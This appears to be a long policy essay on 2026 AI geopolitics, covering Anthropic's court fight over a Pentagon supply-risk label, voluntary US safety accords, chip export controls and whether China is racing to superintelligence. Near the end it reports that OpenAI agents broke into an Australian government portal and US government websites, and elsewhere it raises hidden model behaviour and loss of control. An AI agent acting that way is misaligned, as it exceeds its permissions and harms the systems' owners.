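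The wider worry about black boxes is more reasonable, but it applies to every company's models. At the May hearing, Katsas said the model would still be unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Nobody can yet look inside a model and rule out hidden behaviour, which is also why misalignment is hard to detect. If the Pentagon were mainly worried about this, it would demand better tests from all its suppliers, including those that accept every contract term.

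Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the majority's reading would force a contractor to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic is not in force. Military contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

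On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

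### Trusting the state abroad but not at home

Anthropic was willing to help the Pentagon spy on and hack foreign governments. It also wants the US government to keep advanced chips away from China. It objected to letting the government use the same technology on Americans or give an unreliable system the power to kill.

Someone who fears a dominant China more than their own government can consistently want America to lead and still have good reason to limit what their government does with that lead. A company can decide which government to supply based on its distrust of China, but it needs to judge that government separately to decide on what terms.

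Contract limits are a weak way to act on that judgement. Anthropic couldn't see whether the Pentagon was respecting them, and Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. By refusing, Anthropic kept its model out of uses it objected to, but it couldn't stop the government from using another company's model for them, and only a law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

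Refusing was also expensive by Anthropic's own estimates. The company told the court that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50–100% and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, which limited the damage. Two weeks later, the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court considered one company's financial losses less important than keeping judges out of the military's AI purchases during an active conflict.

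In October, 17 former national-security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, asked the appeals court to reconsider its Anthropic ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that developers would hesitate to build in safeguards if the Pentagon could punish them for any safeguard it disliked. This matters for misalignment because the people who train a model are often the first to learn that it is unreliable. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons. If a supplier can lose its government business after such a warning, other suppliers may keep quiet, and the state would know less about the systems it depends on.

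The former officials also argued that the ruling could deprive the government of access to advanced AI while America is competing with China, and cited Mythos, which has advanced cybersecurity abilities, as an example. So even people who care only about staying ahead of China have a reason to object to the designation. The Pentagon can reply that other American companies also make excellent models, and that a model which might refuse an order is no help in a war. That reply is strongest for weapons and much weaker for defensive cybersecurity, where government agencies were reportedly already using Mythos.

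### What binds the laboratories now

The government asks much less of laboratories on safety. Under a June 2026 executive order, companies can choose whether to submit new models for government testing before release.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI in general) is voluntary too. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, four days after Anthropic lost its appeal case. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as self-policing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

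Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the policy body under Jay Clayton. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael. Part of its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, so Anthropic must now work with a body led in part by the man who called it hostile. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force will review how the government learns about hacks and other AI failures and recommend better responses under agencies' existing powers.

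"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said in remarks quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He argued that being first would make it easier to deal with the dangers of AI, especially those from America's adversaries. He also told CNBC that no American should think halting development was a good strategy, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét*. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a lead partly so that America can slow down, but in the quoted remarks Clayton does not say how being first would reduce the danger from America's own AI.

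A laboratory can therefore skip the government's safety tests without breaking the June order, and fall short of the accord without being sued under it. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic is binding, but it punishes a company for having too many restrictions. Anyone who hopes a close partnership will make AI safer must trust both companies and officials to do more than they are required to.

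### Do companies use China to avoid regulation?

Some critics think the companies encourage fear of China because it helps them escape rules, an argument the legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. He thinks giving them up can't produce a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. In his view, the belief persists because technology companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians like simple stories.

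Part of Abiri's evidence comes from companies' submissions to the White House on the AI Action Plan, including OpenAI's from March 2025. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train models on copyrighted work, and it warned that China would benefit if American companies got neither. Granting either request would have saved OpenAI money or legal trouble even without competition from China.

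Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues make a related criticism in an April 2026 paper on technology companies as power brokers. Officials depend on the laboratories for the models and for much of their information about them, so the companies are well placed to influence officials' views of how dangerous a rival is and what the government should do about it.

The usual reply is that a claim can be true even if it suits the person making it, as when an arms manufacturer correctly warns of an invasion. People with no models to sell have also warned about China, including Jason Matheny in his 2023 Senate testimony. Abiri's figure about the shrinking gap also helps his case less than he suggests, because someone who fears China could just as easily take it as a reason to hurry.

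This reply supports the claim that China is a dangerous rival, but it doesn't show that any particular rule would let China win. If the American lead is six or seven months, a two-week safety audit would use up less than a tenth of it, even if all other work stopped during the audit. A ban on training with copyrighted work might shrink the lead much more. A company that wants an exemption because of China should have to estimate how much the rule would shrink the lead.

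Officials can also judge a company's stated fear of China by looking at its other proposals. A laboratory that truly feared China would accept some expensive measures, such as much stronger protection against spies and a duty to report break-ins. If all its proposals save it money, officials have good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's record is mixed by this standard. It risked billions of dollars in revenue to keep two limits on the use of Claude, which is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid restrictions. But it also supports chip controls, which suit its commercial interests as well as its fears about China.

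## Do chip export controls buy time for safety?

Export controls have probably kept China well behind America in computing power, which makes it easier for American developers to slow down without losing their lead. But no export rule requires them to slow down, so whether the controls buy time for safety depends on what Americans do with the lead.

### How do the controls work?

An advanced AI chip passes through several hands before it runs a model, and the United States has restrictions at each stage:

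1. American companies, mainly Nvidia and AMD, design the best chips. Washington limits their sales to China.
2. Lithography machines print the circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the United States has worked since 2018 to keep them out of China.
3. Factories such as those of Taiwan's TSMC make the chips. US rules reach these factories too, because they depend on American technology.
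4. Manufacturers add high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. China struggles to make it in large quantities.
5. Data-centre operators link thousands of chips together. Developers train a model on them and then run it for users, which engineers call inference.

Chip export controls limit the amount of AI that China can run more than they limit the quality of its best model. As Lennart Heim explained in a 2025 commentary for RAND, a country short of chips can still gather enough for one important training run, but it will have fewer left for experiments, rival developers and users.

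ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimates that China has compute equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip. Dedicated training needs only about 128,000 of these, or less than 5%. If China lost half its compute, its businesses would suffer, but it would still have about ten times what that training requires.

A single misaligned model might be enough for a disaster, and export controls do little to stop China from training one. That is a problem for anyone who supports the controls mainly out of fear of misalignment. The controls do more to limit how many copies of a model China could run in its army and economy, so they are a better answer to fear of Chinese dominance.

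Heim did expect the controls to have more effect on individual models if training runs kept growing. By his figures, China might need 300,000 of Huawei's best chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and it would have to power and connect them all.

### How did the rules develop?

The rules of October 2022 restricted both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, described such chips as "critical for military advantage". Nvidia soon made slightly altered chips that fell outside the limits, and according to Heim, these enabled DeepSeek's rise. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023. Nvidia kept selling China a weaker chip, the H20.

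In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to memory and more chipmaking tools, but the plan had leaked in July and Chinese companies had already stockpiled enough memory for the next few years. In the largest failure, TSMC made about three million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. Heim estimated that the dies gave China as much computing power as a million H100s. If he and ChinaTalk are both right, this breach supplied the equivalent of more than a third of China's compute.

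The Biden administration's last major attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and sorted countries into tiers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies and allies protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

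The new administration was inconsistent about chip sales to China. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which left Nvidia with a $5.5 billion loss on stock meant for China (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Nvidia CEO meets with Chinese trade officials in Beijing*, 2025). It later let H20 sales resume. In December Trump said China could also buy the H200, a more capable chip roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best (Deccan Chronicle, *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*, 2026).

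The formal rule followed in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), it capped shipments to China at half the number that American customers received, required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and let the government take 25% through a tariff.

Beijing then held up the sales. By May, Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips and reportedly feared that the American ones contained hidden vulnerabilities. In August it let some American chips in but required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach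 China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the three months to 25 October. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia stopped these shipments without publicly explaining why.

### What are the rules now?

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad, which they could previously do fairly openly. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres, using chips that cannot legally be sold to them in China.

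A BIS rule now requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule.

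The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so Chinese companies might still rent a few hundred chips at each of many separate sites. That would be little use for training one huge model, but it could be enough to run finished models for users.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which the law firm takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

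Congress may soon go further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
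- The Match Act would have officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment for China, and then impose American controls on foreign companies.

Congress had not yet passed the defence act, but it had passed one every year for half a century. The tracking requirement is mainly a response to smuggling, though the same technology might help countries check whether a rival is keeping to an agreement.

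### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, estimates that the United States received about 72% of new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026 and China less than 10%, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker. The American share of new computing power reached 78% in the first half of 2026.

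ChinaTalk's count suggests a somewhat larger Chinese share, partly because it includes smuggled chips and rented Western ones. Its supply-side estimate was 2.7 million H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total at over 15 million in January, so China's share would have been at most 18%. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate of 2.8 million is weaker confirmation than it looks, because it assumes that 20% of Chinese chips are working at any moment. The author's range of 10–30% gives 1.9 to 5.6 million.

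Chinese figures also suggest that the gap is growing. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast by IDC, a research company, and Inspur, a Chinese technology company. A Russian account of Epoch's research, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that the peak computing power of all AI chips sold grew 160% in the year to mid-2026. The measures and dates differ, but a Chinese state newspaper has little reason to understate China's growth.

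The gap between the best models is harder to measure. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 points on Arena, where users compare two models' answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. That difference means users would prefer the American answer only about 56% of the time. Yet when the American and British governments tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, they found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models. The Arena scores suggest a smaller lead than the six or seven months mentioned earlier, and the hacking tests suggest a larger one.

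Interested parties supply much of the remaining evidence. Anthropic, for example, cites an analysis projecting that the computing power of Huawei's output will fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027. The projection is consistent with the direction of Epoch's figures, but it relies on the two companies' plans for future products.

Nvidia's statements about smuggling have proved unreliable. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. On 3 December 2026 he admitted to senators that smugglers had got computers with Nvidia chips into China.

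The senators were especially interested in Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) says the Justice Department is investigating the company, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that it smuggled any chips. In a separate case, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Nobody knows how much has been smuggled in total, because successful smuggling goes unrecorded.

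Chip controls also can't stop distillation. Anthropic argues that copying a model this way still takes a good deal of compute, so tighter controls would make it harder. That is probably true, but ChinaTalk's training figures suggest that a country short of chips overall can still have enough for distillation.

### Do the controls preserve a margin or provoke a race?

Heim and Dario Amodei both think the controls preserve an American advantage. Heim thinks the advantage is mainly in how widely America can use AI, and he warned in 2025 that a Chinese model as good as America's would not show that the controls had failed. Anthropic, Amodei's company, expects the advantage to grow, because more compute allows more experiments and better algorithms. As evidence, it cites Chinese executives who say the chip shortage is their main constraint. One of them called the effect of supplying American chips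 to China "huge, really huge". Executives who want to buy chips have a reason to say this, but their statements contradict the Chinese government's claim that the controls are futile.

The technology analyst Paul Triolo thinks chip export controls make AI more dangerous. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he argues that controls on compute began as a way to keep dangerous AI from anyone who might misuse it, and then became a way to hold back China. China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. Like Bauschard, Triolo worries that an American lead could provoke China into acting against Taiwan.

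He also points out that the most advanced Chinese AI developers are civilian companies with few or no links to the army. Anthropic says the army buys DeepSeek's models anyway, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both claims can be true, so we can infer little from a developer's civilian status about how the Chinese state will use its models.

Triolo's best argument is that worldwide safety rules need China's participation, and that American policy has blocked progress towards them. The controls have made agreement harder, but they did not end contact. In February 2025, more than two years after the controls took effect, Triolo attended a closed meeting in Paris at which China presented a new network of AI safety organisations.

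Huang argues against the controls on commercial grounds. In May 2025 he called them a failure, saying they had pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips and led Beijing to invest "aggressively" in its own supply chain. Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu* reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Huang wants those customers back, but some of his critics' predictions depend on China failing to build a chip industry, which nobody can be sure of.

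The H200 episode counts against Huang. When Washington allowed the sales, Beijing restricted them to protect Chinese chipmakers. It evidently wants self-sufficiency whether or not America sells. China had also begun its main chip programmes years before the controls. Huang could reply that Beijing learned from the controls never to depend on American chips again. He recently called the policy a mistake that is "hard to unwind", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*.

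Even if Huang is right, the controls could be worthwhile. They reduce China's compute now and may increase it later, once Chinese factories improve. The reduction now should matter more to people who expect the most dangerous period of AI development within a few years, and the possible increase later to those who expect it in 15 years.

### What is the lead for?

In the earlier expected-loss illustration, a country has a 10% chance of falling behind its rival if it races and a 30% chance if it slows. Suppose export controls halve both figures and change nothing else.

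| Choice | Loss without controls | Loss with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Own side races | 0.276 | 0.258 |
| Own side slows | 0.2815 | 0.213 |

Racing and slowing down are nearly tied without export controls, but slowing down is clearly better with them. With controls, even someone with the harsher view of the rival (D = 0.8) should slow down, because the expected loss is 0.249 from slowing down and 0.270 from racing. The case against slowing down weakens as the controls become more effective.

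Controls reduce the loss by 0.018 if the country keeps racing, and slowing down as well brings the total reduction to 0.063. This difference also matters for Triolo's objection. If a war over Taiwan would be as bad as the rival's dominance is in the starting figures, controls that made war four percentage points more likely would leave a racing country worse off than without them. A country that also slowed down would still be better off with an increase of up to 12 points.

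Forethought's calculation that America could slow its research and keep its lead relies on the same compute advantage. But the controls don't favour any particular use of that advantage. An American laboratory can use it to build more capable AI as easily as to slow down, and the government can use it to dominate other countries.

Many supporters of chip export controls in Washington mainly want America to win the AI race. The Senate Banking Committee called its December hearing "Protecting America's AI Advantage", and according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), the chairman of the House China committee accused Nvidia of having "endangered America's lead in the AI race". Huang agreed that America must win but disagreed with the senators about which chips to sell.

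### Can a government that fears China sell it chips?

The Trump administration argues that America must not slow down because China would catch up, but it also approved chip sales that would help China do so. An H200 has about the same peak computing power as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would have increased ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute by more than a fifth. If each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, as estimated earlier, those chips would shorten America's lead by roughly one month.

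This estimate is crude, but a short pause might also shorten the lead by about a month. The pause would at least give researchers time to study the risks, whereas the sales bring revenue. A quarter of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in Chinese sales would be $600 million. An administration willing to give up some of its lead for money can't consistently argue that the lead is too important to give up any of it for safety.

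Defenders of the H200 sales can say that they serve the same goal. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in January that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The administration also refuses to sell the newer Blackwell chips. Epoch estimates that one of the best Blackwell chips can do eight times as much work as an H200 when running AI agents, although a test with Kimi K3 reached only about half the predicted speed. A government could reasonably sell China the older chips and keep the better ones, but only if it believed the American lead was large enough to give some of it away. That belief is hard to reconcile with the claim that every month counts.

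Officials also disagree with one another. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, while the Treasury and the National Security Council were behind November's stricter rule on renting chips. In 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's successful campaign against a bill that would have given American customers first claim on AI chips.

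The sales therefore cast doubt on how much some officials fear China, but they don't show that the fear is mistaken. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored that bill and now backs the AI Overwatch Act, can cite China as a reason against a pause without contradicting his record on chips.

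## Is China racing, and would it refuse to slow down?

China is competing hard in AI, but there is little public evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence. It is harder to say whether Beijing would refuse to slow down, because Washington has never offered it an agreement that would slow both countries equally.

People who oppose a pause because of China often run four claims together:

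1. China competes in AI.
2. Its government wants to build superintelligence first.
3. It would reject an agreement to slow down.
4. It would sign an agreement and then break it.

A country can compete to sell cheap models and factory robots without caring about superintelligence. A government that wants superintelligence might still sign a treaty if it fears losing control. A government might also refuse to sign because it dislikes foreign inspectors, even if it doesn't want superintelligence.

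### China is certainly competing

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Anthropic says Beijing has since put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and that Chinese military strategists hope AI will help their forces catch up with America's and eventually surpass them. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, similarly says the Chinese army wants AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

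China's military use of AI is a good reason to fear it, but it isn't evidence of a race to superintelligence. A drone swarm needs a capable model and a lot of drones, and existing models may be good enough. A pause would also leave both armies free to use the models they already have.

### Does Beijing want superintelligence?

The AI+ Initiative is China's most comprehensive plan for AI, and according to Transformer it does not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. It mainly aims to get industries to use AI, so that the economy grows and can cope with demographic problems. China's latest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but that commits the government to very little.

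Chinese planners also describe AI differently from Aschenbrenner, who compares it to nuclear weapons. In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who promises to develop it may have a versatile tool in mind.

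Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reviewed the policy evidence for The Wire China. They write that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt AGI is imminent and think today's methods are probably not enough to reach it. They found no sign of a major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project. The publication Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's compute, as a state-led AGI project would need to do.

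Published plans are limited evidence, since a government could leave a secret project out of them. China's scattered compute is stronger evidence, because such a project would need enormous numbers of chips in a few places.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want AGI, but Transformer points out that their companies spend a fraction of what Western laboratories do. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison overstates the gap, because Alibaba is far bigger than Zhipu. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that bigger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, thinks true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world.

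It is hard to tell whether China doesn't want to race or can't. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on compute would make little sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less money. If she is right, their restraint comes partly from scarcity and might end if they got more chips. Evidence that China isn't racing is therefore only weak evidence about what it would do with as much compute as America has.

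The same tests give a mixed result for the United States, which also has no government AGI project but titled its AI strategy "Winning the Race". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that there is a real race to AGI, but that it is among American companies. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between the superpowers. These views are closer than they seem, because two countries can compete without effective rules even if only one of them is aiming for superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject the label altogether and add that the race isn't worth running.

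Much of the case that China isn't racing comes from a small group of people. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the Wire China article and the research paper behind Transformer's article. But Transformer also quotes specialists from other institutions who broadly agree with him, including Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Graham Webster of Stanford. Sheehan says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

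### How states misjudge their rivals

Americans have been wrong about Chinese AGI before. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete with it. One official later concluded the warning was just a sales pitch.

Fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first was a major reason for the Manhattan Project. This was reasonable in 1939, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier. But the German army gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942, and the Allies did not learn how little progress Germany had made until late 1944. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several of the project's scientists later blamed their lack of caution in developing the bomb on bad estimates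 of German and Soviet progress.

The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed the Soviet launch sites, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. America was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up.

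These cases show that a country can race against an opponent that is far behind, and keep racing after it learns this. They don't show that fear of a rival is usually exaggerated, since people pick them as examples because the fear was wrong. States also underestimate their rivals. American intelligence thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

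Both mistakes were also about how far a rival had got. Outsiders can download and test many Chinese models, so they have a fair idea of what those models can do. The dispute is mostly about what Beijing intends, and the best available evidence of that is indirect. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that a US government project could monitor how much electricity Chinese data centres use, how well export controls work and what the most important Chinese researchers are doing.

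### Could talk of a race start one?

In "The most dangerous fiction" (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Americans and people associated with them have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world. He calls the story dangerous because China might start racing in response to it.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) build on his argument. They think that if America raced, it would risk losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI.

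*The Manhattan Trap* also raises the last two, but Rendall and colleagues explain the danger of war differently. Planes and missiles are fairly easy to count, but AI is not, so two countries could disagree about who was stronger and both expect to win a war. The researchers doubt that either country would bomb the other's data centres now, because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they think one side might take that risk if it saw the other's AI improving itself very quickly.

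They argue that China has not joined a race, citing its public behaviour and the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They are appropriately cautious, writing only that China does not "yet" appear bent on superintelligence, and they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about it.

There is some evidence that American talk of an AI race weakens the position of people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, and someone who wanted American restraint would have a reason to make it. But it is plausible, because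 American officials similarly cite Chinese ambitions to argue against safety rules.

The expected-loss illustration shows how much this matters. The figures used earlier for a mutual slowdown assume a 20% risk of losing control for a country that races and 10% for one that slows. A person using these figures then has to estimate how likely China is to race.

| Harm of the rival's dominance (D) | Slowing is better if the chance that China races is |
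|---|---|
| 0.3 | any size |
| 0.5 | below 92% |
| 0.8 | below 46% |
| 0.9 | below 36% |

Someone with a mild view of China doesn't need to know its intentions, because slowing is better whether or not China races. At D = 0.5, racing is justified only if it is nearly certain that China would race. For people who fear China most, the question is open, and evidence about its plans could change their minds.

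Suppose a person very hostile to China (D = 0.9) thinks there is a 40% chance that China will race, whatever America does. Racing is then slightly better, with an expected loss of 0.279 against 0.284 for slowing. But if American racing provoked China and raised that chance above about 50%, slowing would be better, even for someone this hostile. An American slowdown could also make China more likely to race, by tempting it to try to overtake.

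### What if Beijing changed its mind?

Hawks can reasonably reply that even if China doesn't want superintelligence today, its leaders could decide next month that they do, and a country that has lost its lead may need years to recover it. Beijing can change course abruptly, as it did when it abandoned its strict Covid controls within weeks in late 2022. Those who argue that race talk could provoke China strengthen the hawks' case, because they too assume that Chinese intentions can change.

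Even if China decided to race, its supply of chips would limit it. If America has about nine times as much compute, as Forethought's Parrack estimates, China would have to pool its labs' compute, buy or smuggle more chips, or wait for its own factories to improve. Each of these takes time, and pooling on a large scale would be hard to hide. A six-month American pause might use up nearly all of America's lead in model capability, but America would still have its chips, and its labs could start training again.

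So the reply is a strong argument for keeping a reserve of compute and watching China closely, but a weaker one for developing AI as fast as possible. It is most convincing where China could catch up without much compute, for instance by stealing American models, and faster American development wouldn't prevent that.

China also has to worry that American intentions could change. On his first day back in office in 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI. A Chinese official who had made plans counting on American caution would have had to revise those plans.

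### How careful are Chinese laboratories?

People who fear misalignment have another reason to care who leads, because a careless Chinese laboratory might lose control of its AI even if Beijing did not want to dominate anyone. Anthropic's count, cited earlier, of three laboratories in 13 with published safety evaluations supports this concern. Anthropic adds that none of the 13 had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. But the count dates from 2025 and covers only published evaluations, so it would miss any laboratory that tested its models privately.

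The US government's test of DeepSeek is getting old too. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined R1-0528, a model from May 2025. An independent assessment from April 2026, cited by Anthropic, found that Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests about such weapons far more often than the leading American models. Chinese safeguards therefore still seemed weaker in 2026.

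Weak safeguards matter more when a company publishes its model's weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have started keeping their best models private, which would reduce this danger. But JPMorgan analysts quoted by Qi noted that two of the summer's strongest Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, were free to download.

All of these tests are about misuse. The best-known recent cases of AI agents acting without permission involve American companies. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a report in the Brazilian magazine Veja, mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several US government websites, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed. These cases don't show that American laboratories are more careless, because those laboratories have the most capable agents and a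 Chinese company might not have disclosed such an incident.

In the expected-loss illustration, raising the chance that China would lose control of its AI from 20% to 40% turned a near-tie into a clear preference for racing. No published work supports or rules out a difference that large.

Chinese law is of little use for the comparison. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say the Chinese government is taking AI risk more seriously. A 2024 resolution that Xi Jinping helped to draft proposed an "AI security oversight system". Officials have been working on a general AI law since mid-2023, but China still had none when Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025. The restrictions they mention on Chinese models include censorship of sensitive political topics, but a model that avoids those topics could still be misaligned.

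### Would China agree to slow down?

At a meeting with Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi said China and the United States should work together to prevent AI risks and keep the technology "always under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Veja. In a speech at the same summit, Trump said AI needed careful handling but that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it.

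Going by these statements, Washington is currently the more obvious obstacle to a treaty. But Xi risks nothing by saying what he did while Trump is refusing, and he didn't propose a limit on how capable AI may become. In their September agreement to hold talks, the two governments promise only to "exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

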